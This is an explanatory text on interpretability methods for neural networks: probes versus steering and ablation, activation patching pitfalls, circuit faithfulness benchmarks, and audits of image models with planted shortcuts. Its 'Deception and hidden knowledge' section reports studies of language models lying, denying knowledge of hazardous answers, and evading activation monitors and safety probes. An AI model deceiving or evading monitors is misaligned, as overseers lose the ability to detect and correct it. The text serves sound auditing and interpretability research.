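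If both methods rely on unrealistic inputs or directions, their agreement may describe a part of the model that never affects anyone. Agreement between realistic checks, such as the projected gradient and the joint removal of income and taxes, is better evidence about actual decisions. But these checks all depend on data that show which inputs are realistic. Suppose the bank gave the auditor only records in which every woman earned 0.2 and every man earned 0.6. Any one feature would then determine the other two, and realistic Shapley values would give gender, income and taxes a third of the credit each.

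## When a probe and an intervention disagree about a language model

The attributions in earlier sections mostly score input features, such as income or a word. With a language model, an auditor may instead want to know about an internal property, such as whether the model represents a statement as false while asserting it. The auditor can look for this property with a probe, or intervene by changing the activations and see whether the output changes.

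Activation patching is one such intervention, but most experiments in this section use two others. If h is an activation vector, w a direction of length 1 and v any direction, then:

Ablation: h′ = h − (h · w)w

Steering: h′ = h + αv

Ablation removes the component of h along w, a direction researchers often take from a probe's weights. Steering adds a multiple of v to h, where v is often the difference between the average activations in two conditions, such as lying and answering honestly.

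### The four combinations

| | Changing the activations changes the output | The output stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **A probe reads the property** | The model probably uses the property, or something the intervention changed along with it | The model may not use the property at this layer, the intervention may have missed other copies of it, or the probe may have learned the task by itself |
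| **A probe cannot read it** | The model may store the property in a form the probe cannot read, or the intervention may have added something new | Neither method has found the property, which does not prove that it is absent |

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) measured how often a readout and an intervention agree across 12 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, and six Llama, Gemma and Mistral models. The readout was the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to an earlier layer's activations and so needs no trained probe. The intervention was steering with the difference between average activations with and without worked examples of the task. Nadaf counted accuracy above 10% as success. Both methods succeeded in 58 of the 72 pairs of task and model, only steering in 10, only the logit lens in 3, and neither in 1.

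On one Llama model, steering produced the right capital 88% of the time, but the capital was among the lens's top ten candidates at most 5.6% of the time. Nadaf proposes that the added direction encodes an instruction, such as "name the capital", which later layers carry out. If so, the two results do not conflict, because the lens tested only for the answer and not for the instruction that steering added.

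The result also depends on how powerful the probe is. When Nadaf trained a small neural network as the probe, it could read the answers in 5 of the 10 cases where only steering had worked. But a more powerful probe creates the opposite risk, because it may learn the task itself.

### How much a probe learns by itself

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. As a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

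| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes predicted parts of speech equally well, but the large network could learn almost anything about individual words, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

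Researchers still use control tasks on newer models, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as the baseline for judging a probe's accuracy. In Nadaf's experiment, control tasks prevented six false positives. When the task was to name an object's colour, the neural network's top ten guesses included the right colour at least 82% of the time on every model. The control network did at least as well, because there are few colour words to choose from.

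*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to probes that predict whether patching with a particular activation will succeed. Activations from early in a chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. On Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, all 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 and 0.26 in AUC respectively, which shows that they had learned more than position.

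Even a selective probe doesn't show that the model uses the property.

### Removing what a probe reads

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) directly tested whether BERT uses a property by removing it from the last layer and measuring how well BERT could still predict words. They trained a linear probe for the property, removed the directions the probe used, trained another on what remained, and repeated this until no probe did better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT's accuracy was 94%, because it could see the words it had to predict.

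| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76% (11%) | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Detailed part of speech | 90% (13%) | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Broad part of speech | 92% (32%) | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Type of named entity | 94% (86%) | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 36 | 94% | 94% |
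| End of a phrase | 83% (59%) | 22 | 94% | 94% |

Probes could detect where phrases start and end, but removing this information did no damage. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, though six properties are too few to establish a general rule. Comparing against the removal of random directions matters most for grammatical relations. Removing them appeared to cause severe damage, but removing 738 random directions caused almost as much, because BERT's layers have only 768 dimensions.

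The phrase result also applies only to the last layer. Accuracy did fall when Elazar and colleagues hid the words that BERT had to predict and removed the phrase information from the middle layers. BERT may therefore use the information in earlier layers and still carry it in the last layer without using it there.

Deleting only the direction that a probe found is quicker than repeated removal, but it can't establish whether a model uses a property, as Jiang (2026) shows in *Refit the Probe*. Suppose the activation stores a property y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, y), and a newly trained probe can read y from the second copy. If the model uses the second copy, its output doesn't change, and an auditor would wrongly conclude that the property is irrelevant. If the model uses the first copy, its output changes even though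 the activation still contains y.

Jiang found this problem in small networks trained to track the parity of a string of bits or the result of a series of permutations. Deleting one direction reduced their accuracy by at most 4.9%. Repeated removal reduced their accuracy above chance by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, whereas removing equally many random directions reduced it by at most 4%. In those nine cases, the networks needed the readable information that had seemed unused. The exception was a Mamba network on the parity task. In one training run, repeated removal reduced the probe's accuracy to chance but didn't affect the network's, so the network either didn't need the property at that layer or stored it in a form that no linear probe can read.

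The type of intervention can matter on larger models as well. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these errors from others with 71.6% accuracy, modestly better than the 66.7% from always choosing the larger class. Steering in 29 ways did not correct the errors, but erasing the same information lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while random erasures had almost no effect. Liu argues that the signal overlaps heavily with directions the model needs for answering questions in general. A failed steering attempt is therefore not enough to conclude that a model doesn't use information a probe can read.

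### The features a probe weights most

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined which parts of a probe's direction affect the output. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly and used a linear probe that detects whether a statement is true. They then applied a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The dictionary in this study had 16,384 features.

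One ranking ordered the features by how closely they matched the probe's direction, and another by how much tiny changes in them affected the model's answer. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though fewer than one would be expected by chance. The team then removed sets of 16 features.

| Features removed | Answers that flipped | Change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's reading, counting how active each feature is | 17.6% | 40% |
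| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 5% |
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 16% |
| Largest gradient | 5.4% | 6% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The features closest to the probe's direction affected the probe much more than they affected the model. But ablating the whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the direction captures something the model uses. The closest features had a weak effect partly because the ranking ignored how active each feature is, much as the plain gradient ignored the size of the applicant's postcode score in the lender example. Including activity in the ranking nearly tripled the effect. The claim in the paper's title is therefore too strong for this probe.

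Features that affect a model's answers also don't necessarily control its honesty. In a test on 800 statements, removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 90 answers, 86 of them from "true" to "false". The share of correct answers fell from 40% to 33%.

### Attribution scores compared with steering

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared attribution methods with an intervention on GPT-2 Small, a small, early language model. They used a sparse autoencoder to split a middle layer's activations into features and trained a linear probe on those features to distinguish positive film reviews from negative ones. They then used SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input to score how much each feature contributed to the probe's result. Separately, they steered 116 of the features one at a time and measured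 how much GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed.

| Scores | Correlation with the size of the effect | Correlation with its direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input | **0.256** | −0.054 |
| Probe weights | 0.096 | **0.410** |

Only the correlations in bold were statistically significant. The attribution scores partly predicted which features had large effects, and the probe's weights partly predicted whether a feature made the next word more positive or more negative, but neither predicted both.

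The three attribution methods share a row because they must agree on a linear probe, as they did on the loan model. Their average score for feature j is:

Scoreⱼ = wⱼ × (average activation in the test sentences − average activation in the reference sentences)

This formula suggests a benign reason for the disagreement with the probe's weights. Both sets of sentences are random samples from the same collection, so the difference in brackets is small and its sign is largely due to chance. For example, a feature with a weight of 2 and average activations of 0.48 and 0.50 gets a score of −0.04, even though increasing its activation raises the probe's output. The weight has the correct sign but doesn't reflect how active the feature usually is, which affects the size of the effect because Xie and Al-Moubayed steered each feature in proportion to its usual activity.

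Scores for individual sentences avoid the averaging and tracked direction better. When Xie and Al-Moubayed ablated features that were active in a sentence, that sentence's own scores correlated with direction at 0.14, compared with −0.31 for the averages.

Both kinds of score were therefore partly right about different questions, and an auditor who took their disagreement as a sign of tampering would have raised a false alarm. But the evidence for either correlation is fairly weak. In ten repetitions with 20 random features each, the average correlations were similar, but none of the 80 tests remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The attribution scores also explain the probe, while steering tests GPT-2, so a low correlation may mean that the probe and GPT-2 use the features differently, even if the scores describe the probe accurately.

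Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network allowed the attribution methods to differ. Their rankings still correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but none had a correlation above 0.28 with the size of the steering effect, and none predicted its direction. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between attribution methods cannot replace an intervention.

In a further test, the researchers edited sentences themselves so that they knew what caused the change. When they added a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence, SHAP identified the changed features with an AUC of 0.79. When they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, the AUC was 0.52, about the same as guessing, even though GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction 77% of the time. Attributions may therefore reveal what a model has added to its reasoning more reliably than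 what it has left out.

### Deception and hidden knowledge

Studies of lying have found both agreement and disagreement between probes and interventions. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) describes a direction that detects and controls lying, and steering with it could reduce the model's honesty rate to zero. *Rift* (2026) describes a direction that separated lies from honest answers with an AUC of 0.93, but adding it did not make Qwen2.5-1.5B lie coherently, and subtracting it restored the truth in none of eight cases.

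Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, found the reverse in Llama-3.1-70B. The prompts gave the model a reason to deceive without telling it to. A probe for deception at the last token of the prompt was right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Yet steering with a direction from that token turned 86% of the model's fabrications into honest answers. Steering with a direction from instructed deception did this for 97% of fabrications, and random directions did it for 35% on average.

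One possible reason is that averaging over many prompts can reveal a tendency too faint to classify any single prompt. The two tests also used different layers, 35 for the probe and 19 to 32 for the steering. There were few fabrications, and many were easy to disrupt, since steering in random directions stopped a third of them. The probe reached 93% once the answer had begun, so a monitor that read only the prompt would have missed deception that was clear in the activations soon afterwards.

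Hidden knowledge is harder to detect because a lie and an honest answer can be the same sentence. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) studied models that denied knowing the answers to hazardous questions. Some denials were lies, since the models had shown elsewhere that they knew the answer. Checking only whether a reply denied knowledge detected lies with an AUC of 0.92 on Llama-3.3-70B, so a probe trained on activations could score well just by recognising the wording.

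The team removed this shortcut by comparing only replies that read "I do not know the answer." Directions based on role-played honest and deceptive characters did no better than random ones on these replies from Llama and Qwen. The team also built a knowledge direction by contrasting questions the model could answer with questions nobody could, each followed by the same scripted denial. This direction separated lies from honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. The lies and honest denials still answered different questions, so the wording of the questions could have contributed to the separation.

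In a small test, steering with the role-play directions made the model disclose a hidden fact less often. A direction can therefore influence concealment and still be poor at distinguishing a lie from an honest denial.

Models trained against an activation monitor can learn to evade it, and *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites work in which harmful outputs got past safety probes.

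The most convincing evidence of hidden knowledge would be an intervention that makes a model give a correct answer it had denied knowing. A steering direction built from unrelated questions can't contain that answer, so the model must have had it, regardless of the probe's result. A failed intervention is much harder to interpret, because patching and steering can miss real effects. Audits of models whose secrets the examiners already know could measure how often such interventions succeed.

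## False effects and missed effects in activation patching

Researchers often use activation patching to decide between other methods, but patching can show an effect for a direction the model does not normally use, or no effect for a component the model does use.

### The steps of a patching experiment

A common test asks GPT-2 Small to complete a sentence such as "John and Mary went to the office, and John gave a book to". The right answer is Mary, the name that appears only once. In a second, corrupted prompt, Mary replaces the second John, so the right answer becomes John. The experiment then has three runs:

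1. Run the model on the original (clean) prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace the output of one attention head with the saved one. An attention head is a component that moves information between words.

The usual metric is the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for Mary minus its raw score for John. The effect of a head is the share of the lost difference that it restores:

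Effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the difference is 3 on the clean prompt, −3 on the corrupted one and −1.5 after patching the head, patching has restored 1.5 of the 6 points, or 25%.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how much the results depend on whether a name is swapped for another or random noise is added to the model's representation of it. They patched every attention head on 500 prompts and flagged heads whose effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. Earlier research had identified the heads that matter for this task, including name movers, which copy the answer to the output, and negative name movers, which make it less likely.

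| Corruption and metric | Name movers found | Duplicate-token heads found | S-inhibition heads found | Negative name movers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped name, logit difference | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Swapped name, probability | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 2 |
| Noise, probability | 0 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Duplicate-token heads detect that a name has occurred before, and S-inhibition heads steer attention away from it.

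The second row is missing a negative head because its metric is probability, which can't fall below zero as a logit difference can. On the corrupted prompt, the model gave Mary a probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. The threshold for a negative effect was −0.027, and the missed head scored −0.022.

Noise causes a different problem, because the model was not trained on it. On clean prompts, the name movers gave the correct name 0.58 of their attention on average. Swapping a name kept this pattern but reversed the roles of the two names, whereas noise made the heads divide their attention between them, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads then recovered about half of the lost logit difference after noise (0.49) and all of it after a swap (1.04). In a larger model tested on factual recall, noise produced a peak in the middle layers two to five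 times as high as the peak from swapped names. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swapping words where possible.

The results also depend on which names are corrupted. When the team corrupted the first John and Mary instead of the second John, almost every variant found all three name movers. Corrupting the second John tests how the model detects the repetition, while corrupting the other two names tests how it retrieves the answer. The two lists of heads differ because the experiments test different mechanisms, so the difference doesn't suggest that either list is wrong.

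Patching can also run in the opposite direction, by copying corrupted activations into the clean run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that restoring a clean activation tests whether it is sufficient for the behaviour, while inserting a corrupted one tests whether it is necessary. Suppose two components, A and B, are both on in the clean run and off in the corrupted one:

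| How the output depends on A and B | Corrupted value of one component copied into the clean run | Clean value of one component copied into the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| It needs both | The output is lost, so patching finds both | The output does not return, so patching misses both |
| Either is enough | The output stays, so patching misses both | The output returns, so patching finds both |

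The lower left cell shows the same problem that made occlusion assign zero to both inputs of min(1, x₁ + x₂). *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes the upper row in language models. When components work in series, inserting corrupted values finds all of them, while restoring clean values finds only the last one. An auditor who knows the direction of each experiment can use such a disagreement to tell the two arrangements apart.

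### A false effect in two dimensions

A single component can carry several properties, so researchers also patch along one direction and leave the rest of the activation alone. If h_A and h_B are the activations on two prompts and v is a direction of length 1, patching from A into B gives:

h′ = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this can create an effect that does not exist in normal use. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 or −1 depending on some property of the prompt, but later layers ignore it. The second determines the output but is 0 on every ordinary prompt. An auditor patches from (1, 0) into (−1, 0):

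| What the auditor patches | Resulting activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |

The two activations have projections of 1/√2 and −1/√2 along the diagonal. The difference is √2, so the patch adds √2 × v = (1, 1) to (−1, 0). Variation in the ignored coordinate has therefore changed the coordinate that matters.

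A probe along the diagonal separates the two kinds of prompt perfectly, and patching along it changes the output. Because the two methods agree, an auditor would normally conclude, wrongly, that the model uses the property. Patching the whole activation reveals the error, since it produces (1, 0), which occurs on real prompts. The diagonal patch produces (0, 1), which never does, so it misleads for the same reason as an application with income but no tax in the loan model.

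A search for the most effective direction is likely to find this kind of mixture. Patching along a direction at an angle α from the first axis changes the output by 2 cos α sin α, which is largest at 45°, on the diagonal.

### The effect in language models

Makelov and colleagues looked for such directions in GPT-2 Small on the task with the two names. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in a chosen way. The property they targeted was which of the two names came first. They searched in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, and in an MLP layer, a block that processes each word separately. Earlier research had found that this MLP layer hardly contributes to the task.

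The table shows the share of the original logit difference that each patch removed, on sentences with names and wording not used in the training. At 100%, the logits of the two names are equal on average, and above 100% the wrong name has the higher average logit.

| What the team patched | MLP layer 8: difference removed | MLP layer 8: answers flipped | Residual stream: difference removed | Residual stream: answers flipped |
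|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 124% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction | 47% | 4.2% | 141% | 74.8% |
| Trained direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 0.2% | 128% | 63.1% |

The disconnected part of an activation has no effect on later computation. The MLP layer compresses 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its activation are disconnected. For the residual stream, the team counted anything the three name movers do not read as disconnected.

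In the residual stream, all three patches had large effects. In the MLP layer, patching along the trained direction removed almost half of the difference, but patching the whole layer slightly increased it. This disagreement is diagnostic because both patches used the same prompts, metric and location. The team also trained a direction on a substitute layer with random weights, and patching along it had an even larger effect than patching along the original direction. A false direction is therefore possible mostly because the layer sits between components that do use the property.

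GPT-2 XL, a larger version, gave similar results on facts. Patching along a trained direction could make it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared when the disconnected part of the direction was removed. Patching the whole MLP layer also had a negligible effect. This may explain why a well-known technique for editing facts works even in layers that do not seem to store them.

### The reply

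Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed distributed alignment search, disagree with this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They reject the word "illusion" and regard the directions as facts about how networks represent information. Their main objection uses a small network from the original paper, which turns an input x into the hidden values (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, so the output is x. The third value carries the signal, and everyone agrees that (0, 0, 1) is the faithful direction, but this direction also has a disconnected part. When Wu and colleagues removed that part and patched from x = 5 into x = 1, the output rose only to 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject a faithful direction.

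Wu and colleagues leave the remaining vector, (0, 0.4, 0.2), at its shortened length, but the patching formula requires a length of 1. Rescaling the vector gives an output of 5, so the faithful direction passes. They expected rescaling to make the loss larger. But the false direction in this network, (1, 1, 0)/√2, also passes the rescaled test, so they are still right that removing the disconnected part does not always separate faithful directions from false ones. Patching the whole activation also gives 5, so it doesn't help here either. It can expose a false direction only in a component that has little effect as a whole.

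Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from the language models weak. Patching the MLP layer flipped about 4% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They note that a patch can remove half of a logit difference without changing behaviour, as when it lowers a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. The experiment started from a much larger difference, about 3.5 on average, or odds of 33 to 1 for the correct name. Removing 47% of it leaves odds of about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a large effect for one component in a task where several contribute. The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Each direction was learned from a single pair of facts, so it may only produce one particular answer.

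The two teams largely agree on the measurements but disagree about what the MLP result means. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, patching in the residual stream flipped 70% of answers, and patching in the MLP layer flipped 4%. In the two-dimensional example, patching along (1, 1)/√2 raises the output by 1 and patching along (1, −1)/√2 lowers it by 1, so one could say that the layer contains two real pathways that cancel. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think exact cancellation is unlikely to be common, and the result with random weights supports their view. An auditor usually wants to know how much the layer contributes to the answer in ordinary use, and under either interpretation it contributes little.

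### Components that take over

Patching misses an effect when another component compensates for the one the auditor changed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that knocking out one attention layer caused another to increase its effect. GPT-2 Small has backup heads that compensate similarly when its name mover heads are knocked out.

Suppose a head directly adds 3 to the output's logit difference, which is 4. When an auditor removes the head, a backup head that normally adds nothing adds 2, so the difference falls only to 3. Patching therefore gives the first head an effect of 1, although its direct effect is 3. Removing both heads lowers the difference to 1, which shows the full effect of 3. If the backup had added 4 instead, removing the first head would have raised the difference to 5, and patching would have wrongly suggested that the head lowers the difference.

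This can happen in practice. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads from models of several families and sizes, using ordinary training text. Later components usually compensated for only part of the loss, but the amount varied a lot between prompts and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect. They found that the last normalisation step rescales the activations, which can enlarge the remaining contributions, and that small groups of neurons stop erasing part of what the head would have added.

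*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that "repair" is partly the wrong word, because the opposing components are already linked to the head in the unaltered model. On the name task, all seven heads that fitted its account were opposing components of this kind. If this is right, an auditor could look for them before removing anything.

A large direct effect combined with a small patching effect is therefore a useful warning that something else in the model is compensating for the patch. The opposite combination is normal for components early in the model, which affect the output only through later ones.

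### Gradient approximations

Patching every component separately is expensive. A prompt of 1,024 tokens gives Chinchilla 70B, a large language model, 2.7 billion neuron activations to test, each with its own run. Attribution patching estimates all of them with two forward runs and one backward run, by multiplying the change in each activation by the slope of the output:

Estimated effect = (a(z) − a(x)) · ∂f/∂a

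The estimate is exact if the output is linear in the activation, but *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identifies two ways it misses large effects. The first is saturated attention. A head's attention to a word often follows the curve σ(s), which is nearly flat when the score s is high. If s falls from 8 to −2, the attention falls by 0.88. But the slope at 8 is only 0.00034, so the estimated fall is 10 × 0.00034 = 0.0034, about 260 times too small. The improved method, AtP*, recomputes the attention exactly and uses the slope only for the rest of the model. This adds less computation than two forward runs.

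The second cause of missed effects is cancellation. If a neuron has a direct effect of 12.2 and an indirect effect of −11.2, its total effect is 1. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by only 9% brings the estimated total to about zero. AtP* reduces this risk by repeating the estimate with the gradient through one layer blocked at a time and averaging the absolute values of the results. In the three worst misses that this corrected, the ratio of direct to total effect was 12.2, 5.35 and 0. The median ratio among all neurons with a direct effect was 0.77. The third neuron had no direct effect to cancel, but two indirect effects might have cancelled each other.

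Kramár and colleagues tested models with up to 12 billion parameters and found that most of the improvement for attention components came from the first correction. They judged each method by how well it ranked components and how many runs it took to find the largest effects, and did not measure how close the estimates were to the true values. They recommend using the estimates to choose candidates, which an auditor then patches exactly. This removes the approximation's false effects but not its missed ones, so they also patch random groups of the remaining components to calculate an upper limit on what the method may have missed. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes another correction, based on a few exact measurements.

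If an estimate is near zero and exact patching of the same component shows a large effect, the estimate is wrong. This disagreement is the easiest to resolve, because the estimate is meant to approximate the result of exact patching.

### Comparing methods that find circuits

Researchers often want a circuit, which is a small set of components and connections that together produce a behaviour. To test one, they keep the circuit and replace everything else with activations from a contrasting prompt. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark on this idea. With m for the logit difference, C for the circuit, N for the whole model and ∅ for the model with everything replaced, a circuit's faithfulness is:

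f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

A value of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the model's logit difference. The benchmark measures the average distance from 1 over circuits of many sizes, so 0 is the best score. A separate test uses a model trained to contain a known circuit. It measures how well each method distinguishes the circuit's connections from the others, using AUC, where guessing scores 0.5.

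| Method | Names, GPT-2 Small | Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each connection | **0.02** | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | **0.07** | **0.73** |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.03 | **0.02** | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

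On Qwen and on the known circuit, the approximations scored much better than exact patching, the method they approximate. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. Exact patching was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples. It also changes one connection at a time, while the test removes many at once, and the effects of single changes may not predict the joint effect. Its lower score therefore doesn't show that exact patching measured any single connection incorrectly.

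The replacement values also affect the scores. On the name task in GPT-2 Small, attribution patching scored 0.03 when it used activations from contrasting prompts and 0.29 when it used average activations. But the benchmark uses contrasting prompts, which favours methods that do the same. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, had already found that seemingly small changes in how researchers remove components strongly affect faithfulness scores.

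*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) measured how often, of two circuits of equal size, the one with the higher faithfulness score behaved worse on held-out examples. For one set of circuits, this happened in 24% of comparisons when the patched-in activations came from other prompts and in 46% when they were averages, which is close to the 50% expected by chance.

Combining methods may help. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several sets of scores and filtering out components with unstable contributions were both particularly effective in a competition based on the benchmark.

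### Several circuits that pass the same test

A model can have more than one perfectly faithful circuit. Suppose again that the output is on if either A or B is on. A circuit with only A reproduces the output exactly, and so does a circuit with only B. Both have a faithfulness of 1 and the smallest possible size, but they share no components.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that in small networks trained on XOR, a simple logical function, many different circuits computed the function perfectly, and each had several valid interpretations. Some of the explanations were incompatible because they described different algorithms or placed the same algorithm in different parts of the network. For language models, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses the term "strong non-uniqueness" for cases where two circuits both pass the faithfulness test but share few connections.

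*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that standard methods return a single circuit for each task and never check whether the model handles all the examples in the same way, which hides the problem. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis to test whether the different circuits were harmless variants of one computation, and found that they were not functionally interchangeable. An owner who has to submit a circuit to a regulator could therefore choose among them, much as a lender can choose among attribution methods.

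If two circuits both pass, an auditor can test them on new prompts and with different replacement values. If both still pass, the auditor can remove each circuit alone and then both together to see whether the model has two independent routes. If it does, the conflict is a correct finding about the model, and either circuit by itself would be an incomplete explanation.

### Which disagreements are diagnostic

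A disagreement can point to an error only if the experiments use the same prompts, patching direction, replacement values and metric. The table separates disagreements that are still informative when these match from those that differences in setup can explain.

| Disagreement | Likely meaning | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Patching one direction changes the output, but patching the whole component doesn't | A false effect, or effects that cancel | Remove the disconnected part of the direction |
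| A component has a large direct effect but a small patching effect | Another component compensates | Patch the two together |
| A gradient estimate is near zero, but exact patching shows a large effect | Saturation or cancellation in the estimate | Use the exact result |
| A different corrupted word or direction of patching finds different components | The experiments ask different questions | Report both, with their setups |
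| Probability misses a harmful component that the logit difference finds | The probability was already near zero | Use the logit difference |
| Exact patching of single connections gives a worse circuit than an approximation | The test removes many connections together | Patch groups of connections |

The conflicts in the first three rows can expose an unfaithful explanation, but they are not evidence of tampering, because all occurred in models that nobody had altered to mislead an auditor.

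## Audits of models with planted flaws

When an interpretability method finds nothing wrong with an ordinary model, nobody can tell whether the method missed a flaw or the model had none. Researchers can remove this uncertainty by planting a flaw and checking whether an auditor finds it. If they also include models without the flaw, they can count false alarms.

### Image models that rely on a shortcut

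In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. In one case, they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty. The other shortcuts were a striped pattern and a blurred background, and the team also used knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They counted a network as relying on a shortcut if adding it to images from other classes changed more than 85% of the predictions to the shortcut's class, and as normal if it changed less than 10%.

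The table shows how closely the maps from four gradient methods matched a perfect map of the tag on images that contained it. Closeness is measured by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. The team treats anything above 0.75 as high.

| Method | Hands, network uses the tag | Hands, network ignores it | Dogs, network uses the tag | Dogs, network ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
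| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, all four methods highlighted the tag about as strongly when the network ignored it as when the network used it. An auditor who took their agreement as confirmation would have raised a false alarm.

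An auditor who doesn't know about the tag may have only ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues simulated this by comparing the two networks' maps of hand X-rays without tags. The similarity was 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. The team concludes that the methods do not reveal an unknown tag, but on its own scale, scores of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, so most of the maps did differ. The difference would help only an auditor who had a normal network for comparison, and only if two normal networks gave more similar maps. The scores also don't show how often an auditor would have found the tag.

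TCAV, which tests how sensitive a prediction is to a human concept, detected the tag and the stripes when the team tested for them, but not the blur. When the team tested only ordinary clinical concepts, TCAV's results for networks with and without a shortcut were statistically indistinguishable. A third approach, which ranks training images by their influence on a prediction, also worked only for an auditor who knew which shortcut to look for.

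TCAV correctly indicated that normal networks did not rely on the tag, so it would have contradicted the gradient maps that highlighted the tag and exposed their error. But the auditor has to name the tag as a concept before running TCAV, so this comparison helps only if the auditor already suspects the tag. Adebayo and colleagues scored each method separately and did not measure disagreement between them.

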